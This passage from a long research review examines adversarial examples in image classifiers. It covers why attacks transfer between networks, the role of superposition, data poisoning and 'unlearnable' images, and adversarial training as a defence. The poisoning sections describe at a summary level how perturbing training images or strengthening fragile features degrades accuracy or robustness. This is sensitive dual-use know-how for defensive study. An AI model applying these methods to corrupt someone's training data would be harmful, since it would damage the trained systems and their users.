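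They also compared the networks' internal features directly. They altered 990 photographs so that the ResNet-50's last hidden layer responded to each as it did to one of ten target photographs, then checked whether other networks' last hidden layers responded in the same way. They measured the match by cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. The average for VGG-16 was 0.333 with a standard source, 0.528 with a source trained at a budget of 0.1, and 0.333 at a budget of 5. For ViT, the figures were 0.066, 0.195 and 0.086. Scores for different networks aren't comparable, because some networks give fairly similar responses to any two images. Within each network, though, the scores rise and fall in the same pattern as the attacks.

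Springer and colleagues infer from the low scores with a standard source that standard networks may share few features with one another. Attacks could still transfer if a few very vulnerable features overlap. The inference goes beyond their data because every source was a ResNet-50. Their experiments show how much other networks share with that design, but not how much VGG-16 and ViT, for example, share with each other.

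### What a transfer rate measures

Slight robustness might improve transfer by smoothing the source network's gradient, whether or not the networks share features. An attack follows this gradient, and adversarial training makes it change less abruptly as the image changes, so the resulting perturbation may depend less on the source network's details. Benz and colleagues found that networks without batch normalisation make better sources for attacks, as do networks whose training stopped early. They attribute this to robust features, which transfer better than non-robust ones and which networks learn first. But they mainly measure feature robustness by how little the gradient changes direction when they add noise to the image, so their results fit either explanation.

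The choice of attack also has a large effect on how often adversarial examples transfer. Examples built on Springer and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 made Xception choose the target class 10.4% of the time when the attack used the usual cross-entropy loss, and 45.9% of the time when it raised the target class's raw score instead. The two networks' features were the same in both cases. *On Success and Simplicity*, which introduced the second method, argues that researchers had overlooked how well targeted attacks transfer because they stopped the attacks after too few steps.

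However, attacks that fool their source model more often don't always transfer better. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) compared several attacks and found signs of the opposite. An iterative attack that fooled its source more than 99% of the time transferred less well than the one-step attack that fooled its source least often. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports that resizing an adversarial example, which is often necessary when two networks take inputs of different sizes, can also greatly reduce its success.

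A high rate of targeted transfer is good evidence that two networks respond to the same patterns, because chance or general fragility would rarely produce the attacker's target class. A low rate is much weaker evidence that they don't, since a different attack might have transferred between them. This applies to Li and colleagues' results across paradigms and to the first column of Springer and colleagues' table.

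### Rival explanations of transfer

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, explained transfer geometrically. They estimated that the adversarial perturbations around an image fill a space of about 25 dimensions, and found that two networks share a significant fraction of it. They also found that different networks' decision boundaries lie close together in arbitrary directions, adversarial or not, so an attack that crosses one boundary will often cross the other.

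Ilyas and colleagues explain the overlap by proposing that the shared directions are non-robust features that both networks use. Their account predicts that a perturbation that fools many networks should also teach a new one to recognise ordinary images, which geometry alone gives no reason to expect. Nakkiran's experiment supports this prediction. The same result counts against explaining transfer purely by the enormous "cat" regions that Salvatore and colleagues measured in 2026, which might overlap between networks just because they are so large.

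Tramèr and colleagues also found cases in which adversarial examples fail to transfer. According to Waseda and colleagues, in one case Tramèr's group added artificial patterns to MNIST digits, trained a linear and a quadratic model, and made adversarial examples that fooled only one of the two. Both models were vulnerable, so vulnerability alone is not enough for transfer. Tramèr and colleagues suggested that attacks may fail to transfer when two models learn different features, which is close to the explanation Ilyas and colleagues later gave.

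Goodfellow and colleagues had explained transfer by linearity. They argued that networks trained on the same task learn similar, nearly linear functions, and that adversarial perturbations line up with the weights, so two networks should make the same mistake. This barely conflicts with the features account, which also predicts shared mistakes, because a weighted sum of pixels that helps predict the label is a useful feature by the 2019 definition. The superposition account also allows for transfer if networks trained on similar data develop similar interference between their features.

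Shared design flaws are a more serious rival explanation for transfer. They predict that attacks will transfer best within a family of architectures, as Waseda and colleagues found, but shared features predict the same if similar designs learn similar patterns. The two explanations again differ on whether a new network can learn anything true from the perturbations. Design flaws also poorly explain why targeted attacks transfer from a ResNet-50 to CLIP.

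Transfer is not always mutual, which at first seems odd if it depends on shared features. Across 306 pairings of 18 ImageNet networks, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* found that attacks made with VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, while attacks in the other direction did not. Shared features can explain this if Inception-v2 uses most of VGG-16's non-robust features and many others. An attack on VGG-16 would then mostly alter features that both networks use, while an attack on Inception-v2 could succeed by altering features that VGG-16 does not use. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result, and an account that also allows one-way transfer is harder to refute.

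*Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* reports that some targeted attacks transfer even between networks with no classes in common. Such networks can't share a boundary between the same two classes, so whatever they share must be lower-level, such as textures or parts of objects. This fits shared features better than shared boundaries as an explanation of transfer, but it doesn't show that the shared features are non-robust.

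The smallest perturbations are the least likely to transfer. Waseda and colleagues tried two attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the source network, and these hardly worked on other networks. They failed even on a copy of the source network saved at epoch 80 of its 100-epoch training. This agrees with the finding in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that bugs are most common among attacks with very small budgets. It doesn't prove that these attacks exploited bugs, because a perturbation that barely crosses one network's decision boundary may not cross another's slightly different boundary.

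## Evidence from inside networks on superposition and entangled features

Transfer rates measure whether two networks respond to the same perturbation, but not what it changes inside them. Since 2022, researchers have tried to explain these internal changes through superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions. Because the features overlap, changing one also changes the network's readings of others, and an attacker may be able to exploit these side effects. A related idea is that robust and non-robust features overlap in the image itself, as when a fine texture is part of a dog's nose.

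### Three features in two dimensions

A layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. In research on superposition, a feature is a direction in that space, and the network measures the feature by how far the point lies in that direction.

In two dimensions, a network can store two features at right angles, and changing one has no effect on the other. A third feature has to overlap with them. The most even arrangement puts the three directions 120 degrees apart:

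whiskers = (1, 0), wheels = (−0.5, 0.87), feathers = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5, so increasing wheels by 1 lowers the readings for whiskers and feathers by 0.5 each. If an image contains amounts *a*, *b* and *c* of whiskers, wheels and feathers, the network's reading for whiskers is *a* − 0.5*b* − 0.5*c*.

Ordinary images rarely cause errors. If a picture contains only wheels, the other two readings are negative, and the common ReLU activation sets them to zero. Errors arise mainly when several features occur together, so superposition works best for features that are absent from most images.

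An attacker can create combinations that ordinary images lack. In a picture with none of the three features, lowering wheels and feathers by 0.1 each raises the whiskers reading by 0.1, even though the attacker has added no whiskers. Lowering a feature below zero means adding the opposite of its usual pattern. The most efficient attack also adds some whiskers. If the changes to the three amounts have an L2 norm of at most ε, this attack raises the reading by 1.22ε, compared with ε if the features did not overlap. For *k* equally strong features spread evenly over *m* dimensions, the largest increase is ε√(*k*/*m*), or 2.24ε for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

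### Toy networks that rebuild their input

Elhage, Hume and colleagues first tested the link between superposition and adversarial examples in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained small networks to compress features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. The networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features stored per dimension.

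The result started a debate on an online forum in 2023. One critic said that a network with more features may be easier to attack simply because the attacker has more features to use. They also cited a finding that deep, narrow networks are more robust than shallow, wide ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if narrow layers cause more superposition. Another participant replied that two networks with the same features and the same number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape.

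*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, August 2025) offers four lines of evidence. The first is a theoretical argument that superposition could explain six known facts about adversarial examples, including why perturbations look like noise. On this account, an attack changes many features whose only connection to the target is that they overlap with it inside the network.

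The second line of evidence comes from toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of them, varying how often each feature appeared, from every input to one in ten. When features were rarer, the networks stored more of them and were more vulnerable to attack. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. With a gradient attack, vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs, so vulnerability depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

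For the third, they trained the toy networks adversarially. This reduced the number of features per dimension, and in one comparison the standard network had about twice as much average overlap as the robust one. They concluded that superposition and vulnerability each cause the other. But many robust networks were more robust than expected from their level of superposition.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, by Adam Elimadi, explains the third result using the features hypothesis. Elimadi gave toy networks 30 strong features, with values up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values up to 0.2. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of feature rarity tested, while standard networks kept all 100 features at two of those levels. On this account, adversarial training removes non-robust features, and superposition falls because the network has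 fewer features to store.

However, the experiment makes that outcome likely. The attack's budget was a tenth of the average input size, more than four times the largest value a weak feature could take. The networks also reconstructed their inputs instead of predicting labels, so "non-robust" here means only that a feature is weak, not that it is also predictive.

### Adversarial training in real networks

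Superposition is hard to measure in real networks because nobody has a complete list of their features. Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of features and rebuild a layer's activity from a few of them at a time. More superposition should make this harder. They tested ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, one with standard training and the others with adversarial training at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of the more robust networks more accurately.

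Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition. Another possible explanation is that a robust network's activity varies in fewer directions, which would make that activity easier to reconstruct whether or not the network's features overlap.

They also counted how many dictionary features were active. In the last stage of the network, the average was 126 for ordinary images, 128 after a one-step attack and 351 after PGD. They corrected their original plot, which had exaggerated the differences. The PGD figure fits the idea that attacks activate many overlapping features. It may also reflect how unusual the attacked images are, since an autoencoder may need more features to describe activity unlike what it was trained on.

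Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can increase the number of features. They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly a layer's activity is spread over the dictionary. If *p*ᵢ is feature *i*'s share of the total activity, the number of effective features is

*F* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

Four features with equal shares of the activity give *F* = 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, *F* is about 1.2. Dividing *F* by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

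In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the number of effective features by up to half in the early layers but increased it up to fourfold in the deep ones. The increase disappeared in a network a quarter as wide. Across smaller networks, adversarial training tended to add features when the task was easy and the network large, and to remove them when the task was hard or the network small.

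This contradicts the general claim that networks become robust by reducing superposition. It may still be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's result, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and is much harder than CIFAR-10. The measure is also limited because it depends on the quality of the autoencoder and counts features without measuring how much they interfere. A network could therefore gain effective features and still arrange them so that it is harder to attack.

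### Toy classifiers and vision transformers

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson et al., 2025; revised 2026 for ICML) studied a toy network that classifies its inputs instead of reconstructing them. Each input contains some evidence for each of *k* classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network must pass this evidence through a layer with *m* dimensions. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the right one.

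The perturbation that most favours a target class over the original one is proportional to

*W*ᵀ(*w*_target − *w*_original)

where *W* is the matrix that compresses the input, and the two *w*s are the directions in which the network reads the two classes. PGD found nearly the same perturbations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula gives the best such attack on any linear classifier, with or without superposition. An independent replication, posted online in 2026, found that PGD also matched the formula when the features did not overlap, although the attacks then failed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, likewise cautions that an attack formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of vulnerability.

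Success rates are more informative. The table gives robust accuracy in the original experiment and in the replication:

| Classes per dimension | Original, 2 dimensions | Replication, 2 dimensions | Original, 5 dimensions | Replication, 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

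The replicators attributed the differences to longer training and a stronger attack, but the trend is the same. These figures also help answer the critic's 2023 objection. Robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions (18.7% and 70.5% in the replication). The number of classes is similar, so it cannot explain such a large gap.

Stevinson and colleagues then asked why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating a network's whole arrangement of features does not change the best attack, so two networks are vulnerable to the same perturbations if the angles between their features match. They proposed that correlations in the data determine these angles. When evidence for each class appeared independently, separately trained networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes appeared in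 pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a circle in which neighbours tended to appear together, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

The replication found the same trend with different magnitudes. Stevinson and colleagues had proposed that features that often appear together end up at angles that limit their interference, but in the replication, such features merged into nearly the same direction when the layer was too narrow.

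To test the idea on images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the ten class scores. They measured how far each attack moved the scores of the other eight classes, leaving out the original class and the target, and compared this with what the overlaps between class directions predicted. These are the results for PGD with an L-infinity budget of 2/255:

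| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Average overlap | Match with prediction (correlation) | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

When the classes overlapped heavily, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also changed the scores for horse and ship in a predictable way. This partly follows from the design, because all ten scores come from the same few numbers. The result doesn't show that these side effects made the attacks succeed.

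The robust accuracy figures suggest that overlap in the last layer is not the main cause of the vulnerability. Going from two dimensions to ten removed most of the overlap, yet robust accuracy hardly changed. The share of correctly classified images that were successfully attacked rose from about 80% to 85%. Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that the vulnerability does not come from reduced capacity. Features may still overlap in earlier layers, however.

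Separately trained transformers arranged the ten classes in similar ways, with similar classes such as cats and dogs close together. But when the researchers started from a transformer already trained on millions of other images, the order of the classes varied at random between training runs. That network was nearly 100% accurate on CIFAR-10. If shared arrangements in this layer explain transfer, attacks should transfer less well between such networks. This was not one of the three predictions the researchers tested on image classifiers. They conclude only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

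### Non-robust parts of robust features

Superposed features may have nothing to do with each other in the image. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, studied features that do, and distinguished three types:

- **Type A** features are robust and respond to patterns people recognise, such as the shape of a dog.
- **Type B** features are non-robust and respond to small parts of those patterns, such as the texture of the dog's nose.
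- **Type C** features are non-robust and respond to predictive artefacts of the dataset that are unrelated to any robust feature.

To find out whether networks learn Type B features, researchers trained networks on relabelled images, whose perturbations mainly contain non-robust features, and tested them on images rebuilt from the features of an adversarially trained network. If all non-robust features were Type C, learning them should not help a network classify the rebuilt images.

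On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, networks trained with random labels scored 21% to 23%. To guard against leakage of robust features, Springer and colleagues also trained networks with a fixed wrong label for each class, and these scored 11% to 14%. They treat the second result as a lower limit on what Type B features contribute.

The second result is only slightly above chance, but it is in the predicted direction. The test also assumes that the rebuilt images contain no separate non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* provides evidence that rebuilding also copies fragile components, which weakens the test but supports the idea of entanglement.

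In *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, Kim, Lee and Ro (2022) tried to separate robust from non-robust features inside a network. An information bottleneck limits how much information passes through a layer while keeping what is needed for the right answer. They added random noise to each unit in the last convolutional layer of an adversarially trained network and found how much they could add before the prediction got worse. They classified units as robust if they could add a lot of noise, and the rest as non-robust.

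On CIFAR-10, one such network classified 79.7% of ordinary images correctly with all its units, 99.9% with only the robust ones and 34.8% with only the non-robust ones. Under PGD attack, the figures were 44.7%, 99.4% and 20.6%. Accuracy with only the robust units was probably so high because the method chose the units for each image using its true label, which leaked the label into the prediction.

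The same problem affects their main evidence that non-robust units cause adversarial errors. On successfully attacked images, the non-robust units alone gave the network's wrong answer 93.4% of the time. But the method had already set aside the units that best supported the true label, so the remaining units were likely to support the wrong one. Tolerance of random noise inside the network is also different from tolerance of a deliberate change to the image. Kim and colleagues found that images generated to activate the non-robust units looked recognisable to people, which fits Type B better than Type C. However, they showed this mainly for adversarially trained networks, whose features tend to be easier to recognise anyway.

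### Whether superposition replaces the features account

Stevinson and colleagues disagree with the 2019 hypothesis about where fragility comes from. On their account, the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each network stores it. For example, the whiskers reading, *a* − 0.5*b* − 0.5*c*, helps to predict cats because of the whiskers, but some of its fragility comes from wheels and feathers, which may have nothing to do with cats. It therefore resembles Goh's mixture of a useful feature and a useless one, in which the fragility is a bug.

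One participant in the 2023 debate favoured this reading, arguing that superposition explains how adversarial examples can be bugs and still be very common. The critic thought the evidence moderately favoured features. Elimadi combines the two accounts. A network that uses thousands of weakly predictive patterns needs room to store them, which superposition provides. An attacker can then both reverse the patterns and exploit the overlap between them.

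The relabelling experiments are harder to explain by superposition alone. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks learn from relabelled images because attacks contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", but they did not test this. In the three-feature example, the best attack changes whiskers, wheels and feathers in the proportions 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so two-thirds of its squared length comes from the whiskers pattern. With random labels, a new network could learn from the whiskers part of the attack that whiskers mean "cat", whether or not whiskers are a robust feature.

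Leaked robust features cannot explain the 43.7% accuracy with shifted labels on CIFAR-10, even if features overlap inside the first network. The attack must also have added non-robust features, as "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) defines them. Superposition therefore looks more like a possible mechanism for part of the vulnerability than a replacement for that paper's explanation.

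Toy classifiers would allow a direct test, since researchers can control both how well each input predicts the class and how much the features overlap. They could train a second classifier on attacked inputs with shifted labels and see whether its accuracy depends on the inputs' predictiveness or the features' overlap. Neither Gorton and Lewis nor Stevinson and colleagues report such an experiment.

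## Data poisoning and unlearnable images

Data poisoning means altering a training set so that networks trained on it perform badly. In an addendum to the Distill comment on bugs, Nakkiran pointed out that the shifted-label experiment implies a way to do this. An attacker could ruin a network's accuracy by slightly changing every training image, while leaving every label correct.

### Correct labels that teach wrong answers

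In the shifted-label dataset, dog images contain a faint frog pattern and have the label "frog", and so on through the ten classes. Nakkiran's argument only renames the classes:

1. A network trained on this dataset gives the true class for 43.7% of ordinary test images. For example, it calls many real frogs "frog".
2. Class names mean nothing to a network. If every training label moves back by one place, the network's answers also move back by one place.
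3. After that move, the dog images with the frog pattern have the label "dog", which is correct. So are all the other labels.
4. The network now gives 43.7% of test images the class before the true one, so it calls frogs dogs and cats birds.

By the same reasoning, the poisoned network's accuracy should fall from about 95% to 16.2%, because the original network gave 16.2% of test images the shifted label and the renaming turns these into correct answers. For the perturbations Nakkiran made with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the corresponding figures are 40.4% for ordinary PGD and 75.9% for the method that avoids features shared with other networks. If the features hypothesis is right, perturbations that contain shared features should make much stronger poisons than bugs do.

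### Adversarial examples as poisons

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, tested the idea directly. They attacked every training image with 250 steps of PGD, kept the correct labels and trained new networks. One version of the attack aimed at a fixed wrong class for each original class. The other was untargeted, which means that it only raised the error on the true class. These are the accuracies of new ResNet-18s on ordinary images:

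| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Unaltered training images | Untargeted attack | Fixed targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 94.56% | 40.14% | 23.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.56% | 6.25% | 7.25% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 66.56% | 45.07% | 3.57% |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 66.56% | 36.63% | 1.45% |

Random noise of up to 8/255 lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only to 90.52%, so training on slightly unusual images does not by itself explain the damage. Untargeted attacks did much less harm on ImageNet. Fowl and colleagues suggest that these attacks push many images towards a few classes, which makes the added patterns less useful for telling classes apart.

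The CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 are below the 10% expected from a network that had learned nothing about real images, so the poisoned networks had learned something but attached the wrong labels to it. When the attack pushed dogs towards "cat", the new network classified real cats as dogs. As in the shifted-label experiment, leaked robust features are a poor explanation, because the faint pattern had to outweigh the clearly visible cats labelled "cat" in the training set.

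Perturbations from an adversarially trained network did little harm, and a ResNet-18 still reached 81.79% accuracy. This matches the control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a new network learned little about the target classes from such perturbations.

When Fowl and colleagues also replaced the correct labels with the classes that the first network assigned to the perturbed images, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 78.98%. The 6.25% matches the result for the untargeted attack, in which the wrong class depends on the network rather than a fixed rule. Dogs might then become "cats" more often than "trucks", so the labels themselves could contain information, as in Wallace's experiments. To check for this kind of distillation, the researchers had the first network label photographs of house numbers as CIFAR-10 classes. A ResNet-18 trained on these labelled photographs classified 30.19%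 of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. That is far below 78.98% but three times the chance rate, so distillation probably accounts for part of the result.

In another experiment, they used fixed targets and the target labels, but removed every cat image. The new network still recognised real cats, although it had learned about them only from images of other things perturbed towards "cat". This does not rule out leakage, because removing the cat images also removed the visible, mislabelled cats that could have outweighed any faint traces of robust cat features.

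### Noise that is easy to learn

*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduces noise meant to stop companies from training on people's photographs without permission. The noise reduces a network's error on the correct label, which is the opposite of what an adversarial attack does. If the network can predict the label from the noise alone, training does little to make it learn anything else about the picture. With pixel values changed by at most 8/255, noise tailored to each image lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.77% to 19.93% on CIFAR-10, and from 60.42% to 12.20% on 100 ImageNet classes.

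Huang and colleagues also reported that ordinary adversarial perturbations, made separately for each image, did not stop networks from learning. This conflicts with Fowl and colleagues' results. The number of attack steps may explain part of the difference. Huang and colleagues used 20, while Fowl and colleagues found that poisoned networks' accuracy fell from 16.53% with 50 attack steps to 9.87% with 100 and 6.25% with 250. The number of steps may also help explain why Nakkiran's networks, trained on perturbations from only ten steps of L-infinity PGD, mostly followed the visible content. Fowl and colleagues also found that the strength of untargeted poisons varied a lot from one attempt to another.

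Noise that makes images unlearnable can be unrelated to real images. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng et al., 2021) gave each CIFAR-10 class one random pattern and added it to every training image in the class, which reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 10.12%. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2021) generated simple artificial patterns without using any photographs, gave each image its own variation on its class's pattern, and reduced accuracy from 94.69% to 13.54%.

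A pattern can therefore be easy to learn without being a feature of natural data. A random pattern that perfectly predicts the label in the altered training set is useful there by the 2019 definition, even though it predicts nothing in ordinary photographs. Successful poisoning is thus no evidence that a perturbation contains non-robust features. The network's predictions on ordinary images are better evidence. If the network learned a meaningless pattern, those predictions should be roughly random, whereas if it learned a real feature with the wrong label, it should predict that label when the feature appears.

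The contrast casts further doubt on Engstrom and colleagues' view that the shifted-label result shows networks learn non-robust features in preference to robust ones. Networks also learn random patterns instead of clearly visible objects, so they may learn whatever is easiest.

### Simple patterns and what networks still learn

Yu and colleagues proposed that all these poisons work as shortcuts. They trained a linear classifier to predict each image's label from its perturbation alone. The classifier fitted 100% of Huang and colleagues' noise, 100% of the targeted adversarial perturbations and 91.5% of the untargeted ones, compared with 49.9% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

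Adversarial perturbations can be meaningful even though they are so easy to classify. In Kumano and colleagues' first theory, every perturbation towards a given class is the same blend of real training images, so a linear classifier could separate the perturbations perfectly by class. Linear separability therefore shows that the patterns are simple, but not whether they also occur in natural images.

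Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, looked for useful information inside poisoned networks. They froze all but the last layer of a ResNet-18, then retrained that layer on 5,000 unaltered images. If the frozen layers had learned anything about real images, accuracy should recover. The table gives the best accuracy from any point in training. An untrained network scored 35.97% on the same test.

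| Perturbations in the training images | Accuracy before retraining | Best accuracy after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (Fowl and colleagues) | 7.96% | 69.99% |
| Unlearnable, separate noise for each image | 24.56% | 39.56% |
| Unlearnable, one pattern per class | 14.49% | 34.09% |
| Random, one pattern per class | 10.03% | 66.79% |

The features hypothesis predicts this contrast between adversarial and unlearnable perturbations. Networks trained on adversarial perturbations had learned useful features and mainly lacked the right labels for them, whereas the features of networks trained on unlearnable images were hardly more useful than those of an untrained network.

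The high score for random patterns complicates this, since those patterns contain no real features. That score came from early in training, before the network came to rely on the patterns, and the network later lost what it had learned. With adversarial perturbations, the network's internal features kept improving throughout training, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed below chance. This difference in how the features changed during training is better evidence than the scores alone.

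Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also found an exception to Yu and colleagues' explanation. One kind of noise, generated from neighbouring pixel values by a fixed formula, reduced accuracy to 13.77%, although a linear classifier could fit only 39.58% of the perturbations. Patterns that a linear classifier can learn are therefore sufficient but not necessary to poison a network.

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) raises another problem for that explanation. Linear classifiers trained on unlearnable images still classified more than 30% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the accuracy of deep networks fell to as little as 10%. If the poison were only a linear shortcut, one might expect it to reduce the linear classifiers' accuracy at least as much. Zhu and colleagues instead measured mutual information, or how much a network's internal response to a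 perturbed image reveals about its response to the original. Poisons that reduced mutual information more tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But low mutual information may describe the failure without explaining it, since it is also what one would expect from a network that responds only to the noise.

### Adversarial training as a defence

Tao and colleagues proved that adversarial training limits the damage from any poison of this kind. If the poisoner moved each image by at most ε, the original image lies within ε of the poisoned one, so a network that correctly classifies everything within ε of the poisoned image also classifies the original correctly. The average error on the original images therefore cannot exceed the average worst-case error around the poisoned ones, which adversarial training is designed to reduce.

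The defence worked well on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 for both sides. These are accuracies on ordinary test images:

| Perturbations in the training images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 85.18% |
| Towards a fixed wrong class | 15.70% | 84.18% |
| Towards the image's own class | 61.35% | 86.74% |
| Random, one pattern per class | 10.12% | 84.57% |

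Tao and colleagues explain the second and third rows with a version of the artificial dataset from Tsipras and colleagues in which the strong coordinate also varies, with mean *y* and standard deviation 1. With 10,000 weak coordinates of mean 0.03*y*, the best standard classifier is right 99.9% of the time. A poisoner who moves each weak coordinate by 0.06 against the label flips their means to −0.03*y*, and a classifier trained on the result is right on only 0.6% of unaltered examples. Adversarial training makes the classifier ignore the weak coordinates, which restores accuracy to 84%. Moving the weak coordinates by 0.06 *towards* the label does almost no harm to ordinary accuracy in this example. In the experiments, too, the wrong-class perturbations did much more damage.

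The success of adversarial training is not itself evidence for the features hypothesis, because the proof covers any small perturbation and the defence worked just as well against random patterns. The defence also lowers accuracy on unaltered data by more than nine percentage points.

The guarantee also requires the defender's budget to be at least as large as the poisoner's. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested a poison that changes one pixel in each image by more than the defender's budget allows, and adversarial training left accuracy at 11.77%. When they adjusted the training settings, adversarial training restored accuracy to 87.07% against "robust unlearnable examples", which other researchers had designed to withstand it.

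### Using non-robust features against adversarial training

A network can recover ordinary accuracy without being robust. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) showed in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* that a poisoner can undermine robustness by strengthening non-robust features instead of reversing them.

In the artificial dataset, suppose the poisoner moves every coordinate by 0.06 towards the label, so that the weak ones average 0.09*y*. During adversarial training with a budget of 0.06, the attack can reduce this average only to 0.03*y*, the weak coordinates' original strength. They still look reliable, so the network learns the same classifier as it would under standard training. On unpoisoned test data, where the weak coordinates average 0.03*y*, an attack of 0.06 reverses them and robust accuracy falls below 1%. The defender needs a budget of at least 0.09,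 which is the poisoner's budget plus the original strength of the weak coordinates. For any data, twice the poisoner's budget is enough.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy after adversarial training, with AutoAttack also limited to 8/255:

| Perturbations in the training images | Training budget | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
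| None | 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Adversarial (Fowl and colleagues) | 8/255 | 77.35% | 46.13% |
| Unlearnable (Huang and colleagues) | 8/255 | 83.67% | 47.25% |
| Strengthened features | 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
| Strengthened features | 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |

Strengthening the features lowered robust accuracy by more than 11 points and raised standard accuracy by almost six. This pattern also appeared on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The hypothesis predicts this pattern if adversarial training normally discards predictive but fragile features and the poison leads the network to keep them.

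But the poison could also have weakened adversarial training more generally. If each image has already moved towards its own class, much of the attack during training only undoes that move. This would resemble training with a smaller perturbation budget, which usually raises standard accuracy and lowers robust accuracy, whatever causes the trade-off between them. The experiment therefore supports the features account of the trade-off but does not rule out others.

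### Unlearnable data in 2026

Researchers are still developing both unlearnable data and countermeasures to it. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) makes images unlearnable using only linear classifiers, which fits Yu and colleagues' view that simple patterns are enough to do this. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (October 2026) is one of the latest countermeasures.

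Unlearnable images give less protection when only part of the training data is altered. In Huang and colleagues' original tests, a network trained on 20% ordinary and 80% unlearnable images reached 86.85% accuracy, against 84.30% with the ordinary images alone. The unlearnable images contributed little, but they did not stop the network from learning from the rest. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports that existing methods still have this weakness. Altering every image in one class works better. When Huang and colleagues did this to the birds in CIFAR-10, accuracy on birds fell to nearly zero and the other classes were largely unaffected.

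Pretraining is a more serious problem for these methods and more informative about the hypothesis. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on CIFAR-10. It reached 84.10% accuracy when trained on unaltered images, 61.82% with Huang and colleagues' noise and 54.20% with Yu and colleagues' artificial patterns. Accuracy on ordinary images fell as the researchers replaced more of the pretrained layers with untrained ones. They also developed noise that overrides the visible content more strongly, which reduced the pretrained network's accuracy to 14.40%.

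The patterns a network learns therefore depend on its earlier training as well as on the dataset. A network that can already recognise animals can fit the labels with less reliance on a planted pattern. The main comparison did not include Fowl and colleagues' adversarial perturbations, which would be a useful test. A pretrained network may already rely on the non-robust features in those perturbations, so they might affect it more than artificial noise does.

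## Non-robust features and shortcuts under distribution shift

A pattern planted in a poisoned training set stops predicting labels when the network is used on ordinary photographs. Natural patterns can fail in the same way when the camera, background or location changes, a change researchers call distribution shift. If non-robust features usually fail this way, some of the accuracy they provide is limited to test images that closely resemble the training set.

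### Fragile features and shortcuts

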